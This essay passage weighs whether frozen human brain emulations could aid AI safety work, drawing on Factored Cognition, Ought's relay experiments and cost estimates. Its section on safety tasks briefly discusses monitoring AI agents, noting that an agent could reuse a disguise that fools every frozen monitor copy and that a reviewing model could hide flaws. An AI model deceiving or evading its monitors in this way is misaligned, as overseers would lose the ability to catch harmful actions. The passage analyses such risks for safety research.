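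The best reply to Byrnes is that weights do matter but need to change less often than he thinks. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and stored memories can substitute for weight updates "for most practical purposes". Changing a model's weights while people are using it usually damages what it has already learned or has very little effect, so developers have good reason to improve its memories instead. The essay states this conclusion fairly confidently, but it describes its plan for training models to use such memories as an untested sketch.

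The reply is strongest for ordinary work such as programming, reviewing and data analysis. Most of this work uses concepts that an expert already has, and a few pages of notes can supply the details. For such work, the progress of language models since 2023 is better evidence than Byrnes's thought experiments. His argument is stronger for research that requires new concepts, and the reply's wording allows for that exception.

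It also carries over to emulations only in part. Developers can train a model over many runs to write notes for a reader who remembers nothing, and keep the weights that produce the most useful notes. A researcher is used to writing notes for her later self, who remembers the day she wrote them. Before the scan, she could practise by working from strangers' notes and seeing what they left out. After the scan, her emulation could follow instructions for writing better notes, but it could not improve through practice.

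## Whether long reasoning can be divided into short episodes

On a long project, a frozen emulation would have to depend mostly on notes. The operators start it from its saved file. It reads a description of the project and whatever earlier runs wrote, works on one part, adds to the notes and stops. Then the operators start it again from the same file, so it remembers nothing of the earlier runs and has to rely on the notes, as a new colleague with exactly the same training would.

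The operators wouldn't have to reset the emulation, but a reset returns it to a state they have already tested and clears any errors that have built up in its activity. A reset also erases little, since the emulation has little new memory.

### Earlier proposals for short-lived copies

The idea of running emulations briefly and then ending them is older than the worry about plasticity. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, noted that people work much better at some times than at others, because they get tired, distracted or bored. Operators could save an emulation's state regularly and identify the state in which it was most productive. For each short task, they would start a copy from that state and delete it when it had finished. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. He also thought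 it would make the copies easier to trust, because their values would have little time to change.

For longer jobs, Shulman suggested letting one copy learn what the job required, saving it again, and making new copies from that second snapshot. This depends on plasticity, because a week of study would be stored in the copy's synapses. A snapshot of a frozen emulation would have the same synapses as the original scan and differ only in its current activity. The operators could still save it just after it had read the notes, then start a hundred copies from that point on a hundred different questions. Only one copy would need to read the notes. But each new copy would remember only as much of them as working memory and short-term plasticity could hold.

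In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an economy of emulations that uses short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs". Operators make a spur at the start of a working day and end or retire it by the close. He expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks that last an hour as the spur experiences it. Spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learned from their tasks would be lost.

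That loss is modest in Hanson's economy, because other copies go on learning. An employer can train one emulation for a job and then copy it as often as needed. In a frozen workforce every copy is a spur, and only the notes and living colleagues can carry anything forward. Unlike frozen copies, Hanson's spurs can also learn during their hour.

### Factored Cognition

davidad's qualified defence of frozen emulations relied on Factored Cognition. The term comes from Ought, a research organisation that tried the idea out with volunteers. People divide work all the time, but the engineers who design a car's battery know that they are helping to build a car. Factored Cognition is more demanding because each piece must be self-contained, meaning that someone can do it without knowing about the wider task. A person who works on one piece of a physics problem might not even know that it concerns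 physics.

Much of the interest in dividing long reasoning into short episodes came from a scheme that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He meant the copies to be predictions made by an AI system, though with emulations they could be literal copies. He wanted to build long reasoning from short samples because developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

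In one of Christiano's examples, a question-answering system doesn't know whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. It can still answer three simpler questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. A litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is about six times more soluble. Someone could answer any one of these three questions without knowing about the others.

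A tree of such questions can become very large without any copy having to read much. Suppose each copy can ask five others for help, and the tree continues for six levels below the first copy. The total number of copies is:

1 + 5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ + 5⁵ + 5⁶ = 19,531

If every answer has at most 500 words, no copy reads more than 2,500 words of answers. If each copy works for an hour, together they would do 19,531 hours of thinking, about ten years of full-time work. But they would match ten years of research only if the problem can be split into pieces whose results fit in 500 words.

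### The programming relay

Ought tried a simpler arrangement in which programmers worked one after another. The trial, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, ran from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and code. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

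The first player worked on the problem for ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and a code editor. Then a player who had seen none of this work took over the document and the code for another ten minutes. A chain of players succeeded when one of them computed the correct answer.

The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Working alone, one of them would typically have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem.

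The result is weaker evidence against Factored Cognition than it seems, because most chains were short. Ought's progress report (2018) records 281 turns, an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem, and 15 of the problems had fewer than five turns. Some of the volunteers could not have solved the problems alone either. So the trial suggests that inexperienced players work less efficiently in a relay, but it can't show how many problems they would have solved eventually.

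The failures are more informative than the score. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. They made good progress, but one line of their code mishandled the first digit of each number, and nobody found the mistake. The program was too complicated for a newcomer to check in ten minutes. On another problem, the answer after 13 turns was off by only 0.00000001.

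One player remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a specific request. For example, one problem required a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

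Copies of one researcher would avoid some of these difficulties. They would all have the same skills and understand the same abbreviations, while most of the relay players were strangers of very uneven ability. They would also have more than ten minutes. But Ought found that players needed several attempts before they stopped racing to solve the problem and began to prepare it for the next person. This is another reason for the researcher to practise before her scan. Her copies would probably also share her blind spots. If she tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, all 41 copies might overlook it.

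### Smaller pieces

Ought also built Mosaic, a program in which people divided questions into a tree of smaller questions. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour experiments with it, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the experiments, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person usually had 90 seconds to work on a piece before someone else took over.

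A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, roughly 12 times as long. If those hours are clock time, the total effort was even greater, because several people worked at once. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, but Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It cautiously judged the method "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

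An overhead of 12 would more than cancel the gain from running an emulation at ten times human speed, unless many copies worked on different pieces at once. But 90 seconds is an extreme limit, and participants found it frantic. Ought came to prefer giving people longer to think and limiting how much they could write to one another, for instance to 400 characters. An emulation with hour-long episodes would be closer to that arrangement.

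Checking work in pieces proved difficult as well. In an experiment that Ought reported in 2020, each participant saw one step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* reports that participants could expose some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even though the arguments had only one to five steps. Whether a sentence in a review supports a claim often depends on the sentences around it. Proofs should be easier to check in pieces, because each step follows from earlier ones by explicit rules.

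Language-model agents now face a similar problem. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that tests of a new agent don't show how its reliability changes after deployment, as it compresses its history, searches a growing store of memories and revises outdated facts. The emulation's notes would need the same upkeep. A project could fail in its third month because an old note contradicted a newer one, even if every copy reasoned well.

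### How many notes an episode can use

Reading notes takes time from the work they are meant to help. As an illustration, suppose an episode lasts 60 minutes of the emulation's own time and the emulation reads 250 words a minute. If every episode has to begin with N words of notes, the minutes left for work are:

W = 60 − N / 250

| Length of the notes | Time spent reading | Time left for work |
|---|---|---|
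| 1,000 words | 4 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 5,000 words | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10,000 words | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 15,000 words | 60 minutes | None |

Faster hardware doesn't change these numbers. At ten times human speed, the emulation would read 5,000 words in two minutes of real time, but that would still use 20 of its 60 subjective minutes. Adding copies doesn't help either, because every copy that needs the notes has to read them first.

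The limit applies to the whole project as well as to each episode. Suppose each episode lasts an hour, and an hour of work produces 200 words of notes that every later episode has to read. As the notes grow, each episode has less time to work and so adds less to them. After 52 episodes, reading takes half the hour. The total time spent working can never reach 75 hours, or about two working weeks, however many episodes the operators run, because the notes would then be 15,000 words long and take the whole hour to read.

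The calculation overestimates how much the emulation could read, since few people can read a proof at 250 words a minute. It also assumes that the emulation can use everything it has read, but the emulation might have to turn back to the first page to find out what a symbol meant.

The limit would ease if the emulation could think clearly for two hours, because it could then read twice as much before running out of time. The operators could also assign some copies to edit the notes. Three copies could each cut 5,000 words to about 1,700, saving the next worker 40 minutes of reading. Some relay players used their turns to tidy the notes, and a reader of the write-up suggested reserving one turn in every few for someone who would do only that.

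But an editor has to guess which details will matter. Suppose an early copy finds that a method fails because it assumes two quantities are independent. The editor records only that the method fails. A month later, another copy finds a case in which the two quantities are independent, but it has no reason to try the method again.

More explanation doesn't always make notes more useful, either. The discussion of the relay describes an experiment in which people learned to use a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers speculated that the theory led people to stop experimenting too early.

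Search reduces how much a copy has to read, because it can consult only the pages that concern its question. The collection could then grow to any size. Search works well when the copy knows what it is looking for, such as a test for whether a number is prime, but badly when the important discovery is that two results filed under different headings are about the same thing, because perhaps no copy will ever see both.

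### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) doubted that short-lived workers could produce ideas too difficult for any of them to understand. He imagined copies of a clever agent that knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy runs for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes.

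Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it has no simple everyday equivalent. Acceleration gives a rough idea of a second derivative, but he saw no metaphor that would explain this method to someone without calculus well enough for her to use it in a design. Even if one existed, he thought someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent that metaphor.

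The copies could get around this by simulating a computer program from written instructions, which Byrnes noted can be done for any program. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The program might be intelligent, but the copies would not know what it was doing or whether the result was helpful or harmful, so their good intentions would be no protection. This is a serious objection, since people hoped to trust emulations because they began as human beings.

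Christiano replied in the same post. He thought that even people with only a short time each would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. He described the disagreement as being about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

He agreed that a system made of trustworthy copies isn't necessarily trustworthy. He thought systems go wrong because something in them searches hard for a harmful result, or for whatever scores well regardless of the harm. He hoped the copies could combine their work without starting such a search, in which case he saw no reason to expect the system to work against its purpose. He conceded that well-meaning copies could still start one by mistake.

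### How short is too short

In the comments, someone arguing Christiano's side asked whether 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, could really fail to match one scientist who thinks for a year. The sceptic thought they probably could match the one scientist, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, unless they acted as "human transistors", carrying out tiny steps of a calculation that none of them understood.

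The sceptic's reason was the time each scientist would need to catch up. A scientist with a week might spend a day or two learning what the others had found and still have several days left. With 30 minutes, she might never catch up. Another commenter thought that even a week could be too short for the most creative problems, because each scientist would spend it digesting the results so far and then disappear, leaving the next to do the same. The last row of the table above shows the same situation with an hour instead of a week.

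Both sides allowed for great inefficiency. A hundred thousand weeks is more than 1,900 years of work, done to match a single year. That might be acceptable in an argument about what is possible in principle, but the operators of an emulation would have to pay for the computing.

An hour falls between the cases on which the commenters agreed and those on which they disagreed, and is closer to the ten-minute case. But the emulated researcher starts with far more knowledge than Yudkowsky's agents. If her original understood Hessian-free optimisation, every copy does too. His objection would apply later, when she first reached an idea that would have taken her original several weeks to learn.

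The side that favoured dividing the work also forecast a good chance that people could learn to break up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation. It expected good demonstrations within one to two years, although not complete ones for the hardest tasks. Two years later, a reader asked whether these had appeared and suggested that they had not. The reply was that researchers had made reasonable progress on easier problems in physics, but much more slowly than the forecaster had hoped. This is only weak evidence against Factored Cognition, because few people were working on the question and their tools were new.

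### Whether understanding can be written down

The best argument for dividing research into episodes is that people can share anything they can formalise. Somebody who has never studied calculus can follow a written rule for finding a derivative. On this view, a group applying rules could reach whatever an expert reaches by intuition, only much more slowly. A group can even divide a single theory. If the theory has to satisfy two conditions, a different worker can be responsible for each, and neither has to hold the whole theory in mind.

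Mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have never read. An emulation could similarly use a result from an earlier episode if the notes stated exactly what it was and when it applied. A theorem that took 40 hours to prove might need only 50 words in the notes, and the assumption of 200 words per hour of work would then be much too pessimistic.

But somebody has to produce the formal version first. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, guided by an intuition he could not express in equations. James Clerk Maxwell read this work and expressed it in a few lines of mathematics. Frozen copies of a physicist could use Maxwell's equations if they had them in their notes. It is much less clear that they could have produced the equations from Faraday's notebooks, since no copy could have become familiar with all the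 notebooks at once.

A researcher also has to know which rule to use. A copy with a list of 500 theorems might apply any of them correctly and still not see which one would help. Experts often see this immediately, but they have usually had long practice with the theorems. The copies could instead try the theorems one by one, or divide the list among themselves. That could work well when a wrong choice fails quickly, as in much of programming, but it would work badly if each attempt took a week or if nobody could recognise success.

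Those who favoured dividing the work accepted that notes cannot convey some skills. A person may learn a skill that is stored only in her brain's connections, and that she can use only when she faces the same kind of problem again. Other workers would have to work out the task for themselves from scratch. For the emulation, this matters only when the project requires a skill that the researcher lacked at the time of the scan.

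Researchers could test this without an emulation by giving mathematicians a hard exercise from a late chapter of a graduate textbook, in a field none of them had studied. Each mathematician would work for an hour and then leave notes for the next, who would be new to the problem. Another mathematician would study the book alone for several weeks and then try the same exercise. This would be a human counterpart to testing a language model on an invented textbook.

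Even some people sympathetic to Ought's work did not expect a small group to pass a test like this without extra help, such as software that reuses earlier answers. So a failure might only mean the group was too small. A success would be more informative, but it would somewhat overstate what an emulation could do, because each mathematician's brain would keep learning during her hour.

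## What a frozen emulation would add to safety work

Much safety work doesn't require mastering a new subject. Companies that run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need people to read records of what the agents did and notice anything suspicious, and to check arguments that a new system is safe. An expert can often do this with what she already knows, so a frozen copy of her might be able to do it too.

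### Which tasks need new learning

| Task | What the emulation must remember while it works | What it must remember from earlier episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: decide whether an agent's latest actions are suspicious | The agent's instructions and its last few actions | Little, unless the agent spreads an attack over weeks |
| Reviewing a proof about an AI system | The theorem, the definitions and the current step | Which parts it has checked, which notes can record |
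| Judging an AI system's proposal | Its own objections and the system's answers to them | Any new concepts in the proposal, and how earlier proposals turned out |
| Finding a new theory of alignment | The part it is working on | Months of growing familiarity with its own new ideas |

Monitoring is the safety task that best suits a frozen emulation. The operators can restart it for every record, so it reads the thousandth as freshly as the first. But because the emulation can't learn, an agent that found a disguise that fooled it could use the same disguise on every copy until somebody else noticed.

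Software can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, so an expert reviewer is most useful for checking whether the theorem applies to the real system. For example, a proof that an AI system will stay within some limit might assume that nobody can alter the system's code. A researcher who knows how companies run their systems could spot this problem within minutes, and her emulation probably could too.

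A frozen emulation's ability to judge a proposal would depend on how familiar the ideas were. Suppose an AI system proposes a way to train its successor and argues that the successor will be safe. If the method resembles one the researcher knew, her emulation could look for the usual flaws. If it depends on concepts the system has invented, the emulation would be like Byrnes's student on her first day with the linear algebra textbook, and might be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. A living reviewer could study the concepts for a month, and she would get better at judging proposals as she found out which earlier ones had failed.

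Finding a new theory needs the most learning, because each result changes how a researcher thinks about the next. Frozen emulations could do this only if people can divide the work into short episodes, which nobody has shown is possible. That leaves monitoring, reviewing and the easier kinds of judging, which companies can also give to language models.

### The comparison with GPT-4

In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Byrnes dismissed frozen emulations partly because "GPT-4 already exists and is safe". He wrote that an army of frozen emulations could monitor the internet, but that GPT-4 could too.

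The part of this argument about ability has become much stronger since 2023, because language models can now do olympiad mathematics and some tasks that take skilled people many hours. A frozen emulation would also have to compete with the models available when it is finished, which will probably be better still.

The safety claim holds up less well now. GPT-4 was presumably safe because it wasn't capable enough to do much harm, and that reason doesn't apply to its successors. A model that can find a subtle flaw in another system's proposal can probably also hide one. If a company trains the reviewing model and the one it reviews in similar ways, the reviewer may share the fault it is supposed to find.

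A frozen emulation could be useful even if it was no better than a language model, as long as it made different mistakes. Suppose a model monitoring for dangerous actions misses 5 per cent of them. If a second monitor also missed 5 per cent, but for unrelated reasons, both would miss only 0.25 per cent. If the second monitor was a similar model that missed half of what the first one missed, both would miss 2.5 per cent, ten times as many.

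Living experts, like an emulation, would make different mistakes from a language model, and they can learn. Scanning the researcher would kill her, so the operators would exchange one person who can learn for many copies that can't. This makes sense only if the operators need more of her time than she could give, or need it faster. They would also need good reasons to trust the copies.

### Whether a copied human is easier to trust

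One participant in the dialogue argued that we have reason to trust an upload more than a language model because we know roughly how human minds work, or at least the signs that something is seriously wrong with one, and people usually fail in familiar ways. A colleague who was lying, exhausted or losing touch with reality would probably show it in ways other people recognise.

This depends on the emulation working as a brain does. The organiser had suggested training a large neural network to predict brain activity the way a language model predicts text. Lisa Thiergart objected that there would be less reason to expect such a network to share human values. It might produce the same outputs as a brain by a different process, then behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in its training. Another participant agreed and added that the builders of a model based on the brain's physical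 mechanisms could deduce its behaviour from those mechanisms instead of extrapolating from examples.

Thiergart added that the argument for trusting an emulation holds only to the extent that the emulation is faithful. A frozen emulation is unfaithful by design, although the difference may take minutes or hours to show. Someone who trusts the researcher's opinion of a short proof has good reason to trust her emulation's opinion too, if the scan was accurate. They have less reason to trust the emulation's behaviour after a day of continuous running, because a living brain would have changed in many ways by then and the emulation would not.

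Freezing makes an emulation easier to test. Operators could put the same saved state through thousands of situations and know that the copy they used later would start from that state. But this doesn't favour emulations over language models, because developers can keep a model's weights fixed and test it the same way.

Sceptics doubt that an emulation's human origins would matter much. Drugs and small genetic differences can change personality, which suggests that a slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like someone who was drunk or insane. Researchers have also put far more effort into training, testing and interpreting language models than they are likely to put into emulations. Operators could read the state of every simulated neuron, so an emulation would be no harder to inspect than a language model, but they would have less experience of what to look for.

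Even a perfect copy of a trusted researcher might not be trustworthy. Her colleagues have seen how she behaves with a body, a family and a future. Her emulation would wake up in a computer, learn that the original researcher was dead, and know that the operators would end this run within the hour. Nobody has seen how a person behaves in that position.

One commenter expected few people to volunteer for a scan that would kill them, and thought that anyone who did would be deeply atypical and "potentially a dangerous fanatic". Others pointed to astronauts and to mountaineers who had attempted climbs that killed most people who tried them before. Somebody about to die of cancer might have little to lose. The first commenter replied that volunteers would also have to be able to do the research, which leaves a small group to choose from.

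Operators therefore have the most reason to trust a human copy on short, familiar tasks, and the least on long runs where it has a lot of power. But a living colleague can also most easily catch mistakes in short, familiar tasks, so the operators gain the least from trusting the copy with them.

### When it could exist and what it would cost

Schons thinks researchers might convincingly emulate a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The forecast also depends on first succeeding with much smaller brains, and it seems to be for a generic human brain, not a particular researcher's.

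AI that could do nearly all intellectual work as well as people would speed up the development of brain emulation, but it could not make neurons grow faster. With such AI, a rough estimate is that finding the rules by which neurons work and change would take three to twelve months, testing the method on a mouse would take two to four, and scanning a person would take another two to four. The builders of a frozen emulation could skip much of the first step, since they wouldn't need the rules for long-term plasticity, but they would still need at least four to eight months for the other two steps. By then, AI systems would already have been doing the work the emulation was meant to help with.

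The main running cost is computer memory. The unit in the table is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the prices assume each chip costs $2 an hour.

| Estimate for one emulation | Memory | H100s or equivalent | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 million gigabytes | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Central | 2 million gigabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| High | 3.5 million gigabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |

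These figures come from a rough 2026 calculation done with an AI model's help, and nobody has tested them on real hardware. The calculation assumes 86 billion neurons, each simulated in five sections, and 170 trillion synapses. The computer updates a synapse only when a pulse reaches it. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second, while the simulation runs at 10,000 steps a second, so updating only on pulses avoids more than 99.9 per cent of the updates. The low and central estimates also assume the builders can discard many of the weakest synapses. No one has shown that a realistic simulation would still work after that, and some of the discarded synapses might hold part of what the researcher knew.

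All three estimates include memory for long-term plasticity, which a frozen emulation doesn't need. Even if the builders keep every synapse, a frozen emulation needs only about 10 bytes for each one, or 1.7 million gigabytes in total, which is about half of the high estimate. If the saving is similar in the central case, a frozen emulation would cost around $20,000 an hour.

A frozen emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. Going much faster would be difficult, because thousands of chips must all finish simulating each tenth of a millisecond of brain time before any can start the next. At five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's own time would cost $4,000, or 20 times as much as a senior researcher at $200 an hour.

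Dividing research among many copies would multiply this cost. The tree of 19,531 one-hour episodes described earlier would cost about $78 million, compared with about $4 million for the same number of hours from living researchers. A copy that spent its first 20 minutes reading notes would cost more than $1,300 before it began to work. The computing power needed for one emulation could instead run hundreds of copies of a leading language model.

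Commenters on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* estimated how much hardware an upload would need, and their results depended heavily on their assumptions. One multiplied a series of guesses to get 300,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, then acknowledged that the number of synapses used was ten times too high. With that corrected, the hardware for one upload would cost about $3 billion. The guesses included a factor of five for continuous learning, so the hardware for a frozen upload would cost about $600 million. Another commenter estimated that all the AI chips in the world could run almost 10,000 emulations with simple neurons, but no more than one if each neuron needed a detailed electrical model.

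Emulations might need much less compute if their builders trained a smaller network to imitate one. But Thiergart's objection would then apply again, since the smaller network might copy what the emulation did without working in the same way. The savings would probably not be worth it, because trust is the main reason to prefer an emulation to a language model.

Costs like these could still be acceptable if governments stopped the development of more capable AI for long enough. Emulations would then compete only with existing AI systems, and there might be time to build them. One rough guess is that there is a 10 per cent chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply and, if they would, a 10 per cent chance of such a halt. The chance of both is therefore 1 per cent. These numbers are little more than intuition, but doubling both would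 still give only 4 per cent.

### What emulation research could teach AI developers

Emulations would be more useful if they could learn, but to make that possible, researchers would have to find out how activity changes synapses, and their results could also show AI developers how brains learn. The dialogue ends with a list of unanswered questions, which includes the worry that uploading technology overlaps with the technology for unsafe brain-like AI, and the caveat that rapid AI progress may already have made this worry moot.

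The argument that emulation research is harmful rests on the claim that nobody can jump straight to a complete emulation. Researchers would first produce partial ones, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over weeks. Weak partial emulations would leave the project far from its goal, while AI developers would probably get hold of powerful ones and combine them with their own methods. On this view, solving anything between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem does harm, and only complete success helps. A single secret project might avoid the danger, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years.

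Byrnes calls his preferred kind of upload a "binary blob", a program that perfectly simulates one very clever and kind adult but that nobody understands. Changing parts of it at random would mostly just break it. People could run many fast copies and let them take their time over building safe AI.

Researchers who understood how an upload worked could do far more dangerous things with it, such as giving it ten times as many neurons in its cortex or replacing its human drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes thinks that if this knowledge became public, the first brain-like AI that was not a copy of anybody would probably follow the first uploads within a couple of years.

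A frozen emulation resembles the binary blob in that its builders could copy synapse strengths without knowing how they change. But the copies in Byrnes's example would need to learn if they were to work on a hard problem for years, so a frozen emulation would be far less useful than the blob, though it would keep much of the blob's safety.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone could build the blob, and not only because of plasticity. When a mother breastfeeds, certain neurons in her brain fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. These neurons are unusually easy to study, and researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to explain. Even so, it seems to have taken them decades to reproduce the pulses in a model built from the properties of single cells. If other circuits are as difficult, researchers might have to understand a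 good deal about the brain before they could make a frozen emulation think for even a minute.

It is uncertain how much all this would speed up AI. One rough estimate is based on the assumptions that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 per cent, or less than one day for each year of AI progress. But this treats emulation research as average neuroscience. A project that discovered how the cortex learns would be very unusual, and the argument that emulation research is harmful is mainly about such projects.

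Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at complete emulation would probably do harm, but he strongly supports some projects to map the brain's wiring. He believes the danger lies in learning how an animal works out something new, and that a map mostly shows what the animal already knows. Many small studies have already examined the circuits of the cortex in detail, so he expects AI developers to learn little about them from a large map. Alignment researchers could learn more from it about the regions that produce innate drives such as compassion, which scientists have so far studied a few groups of cells at a time.

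His opponent in that discussion replied that safety researchers have often accepted slightly faster AI progress in return for a promised gain in safety, and that the results have been bad. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such bargains, but Byrnes could still be right about this one.

By Byrnes's reasoning, a frozen emulation would be harmless but not very useful, because it could only apply existing knowledge. Language models can already do that, so the emulation would give AI developers nothing new. The risk is that its builders would go on to work on plasticity, since they would have a strong reason to want an expert that could form lasting memories.

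### Whether any emulation would be enough

In his comment, davidad didn't explain why he thought even uploads that could learn would not save the world. Other commenters on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* disagreed about what fast researchers could achieve. One thought that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that the researchers would choose a plausible-sounding but wrong answer, and that everyone would die as a result.

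Frozen emulations would have trouble avoiding that mistake. A living community might find the error because young researchers grow up with the new theory and see problems its inventors missed. A thousand copies of one researcher would all approach the theory with the habits she had on the day of the scan. Scanning people who disagreed would help, but none of their copies could spend years becoming an expert on the theory they were supposed to criticise.

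Some commenters thought uploads should do more than research. One hoped to upgrade them, and another wanted them to be smarter and faster than any hostile AI so that it could not overpower them. Frozen emulations running at five times human speed would not meet that second goal. Making them much more intelligent would mean changing the brains that people had trusted, and the upgraded versions would no longer have a human track record.

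Even a correct solution would help only if AI companies used it. One sceptic pointed out that people already know a strategy that would certainly work: not building AI that could escape human control. Not everyone will follow it, and the sceptic saw no reason to expect everyone to follow advice from uploads either.
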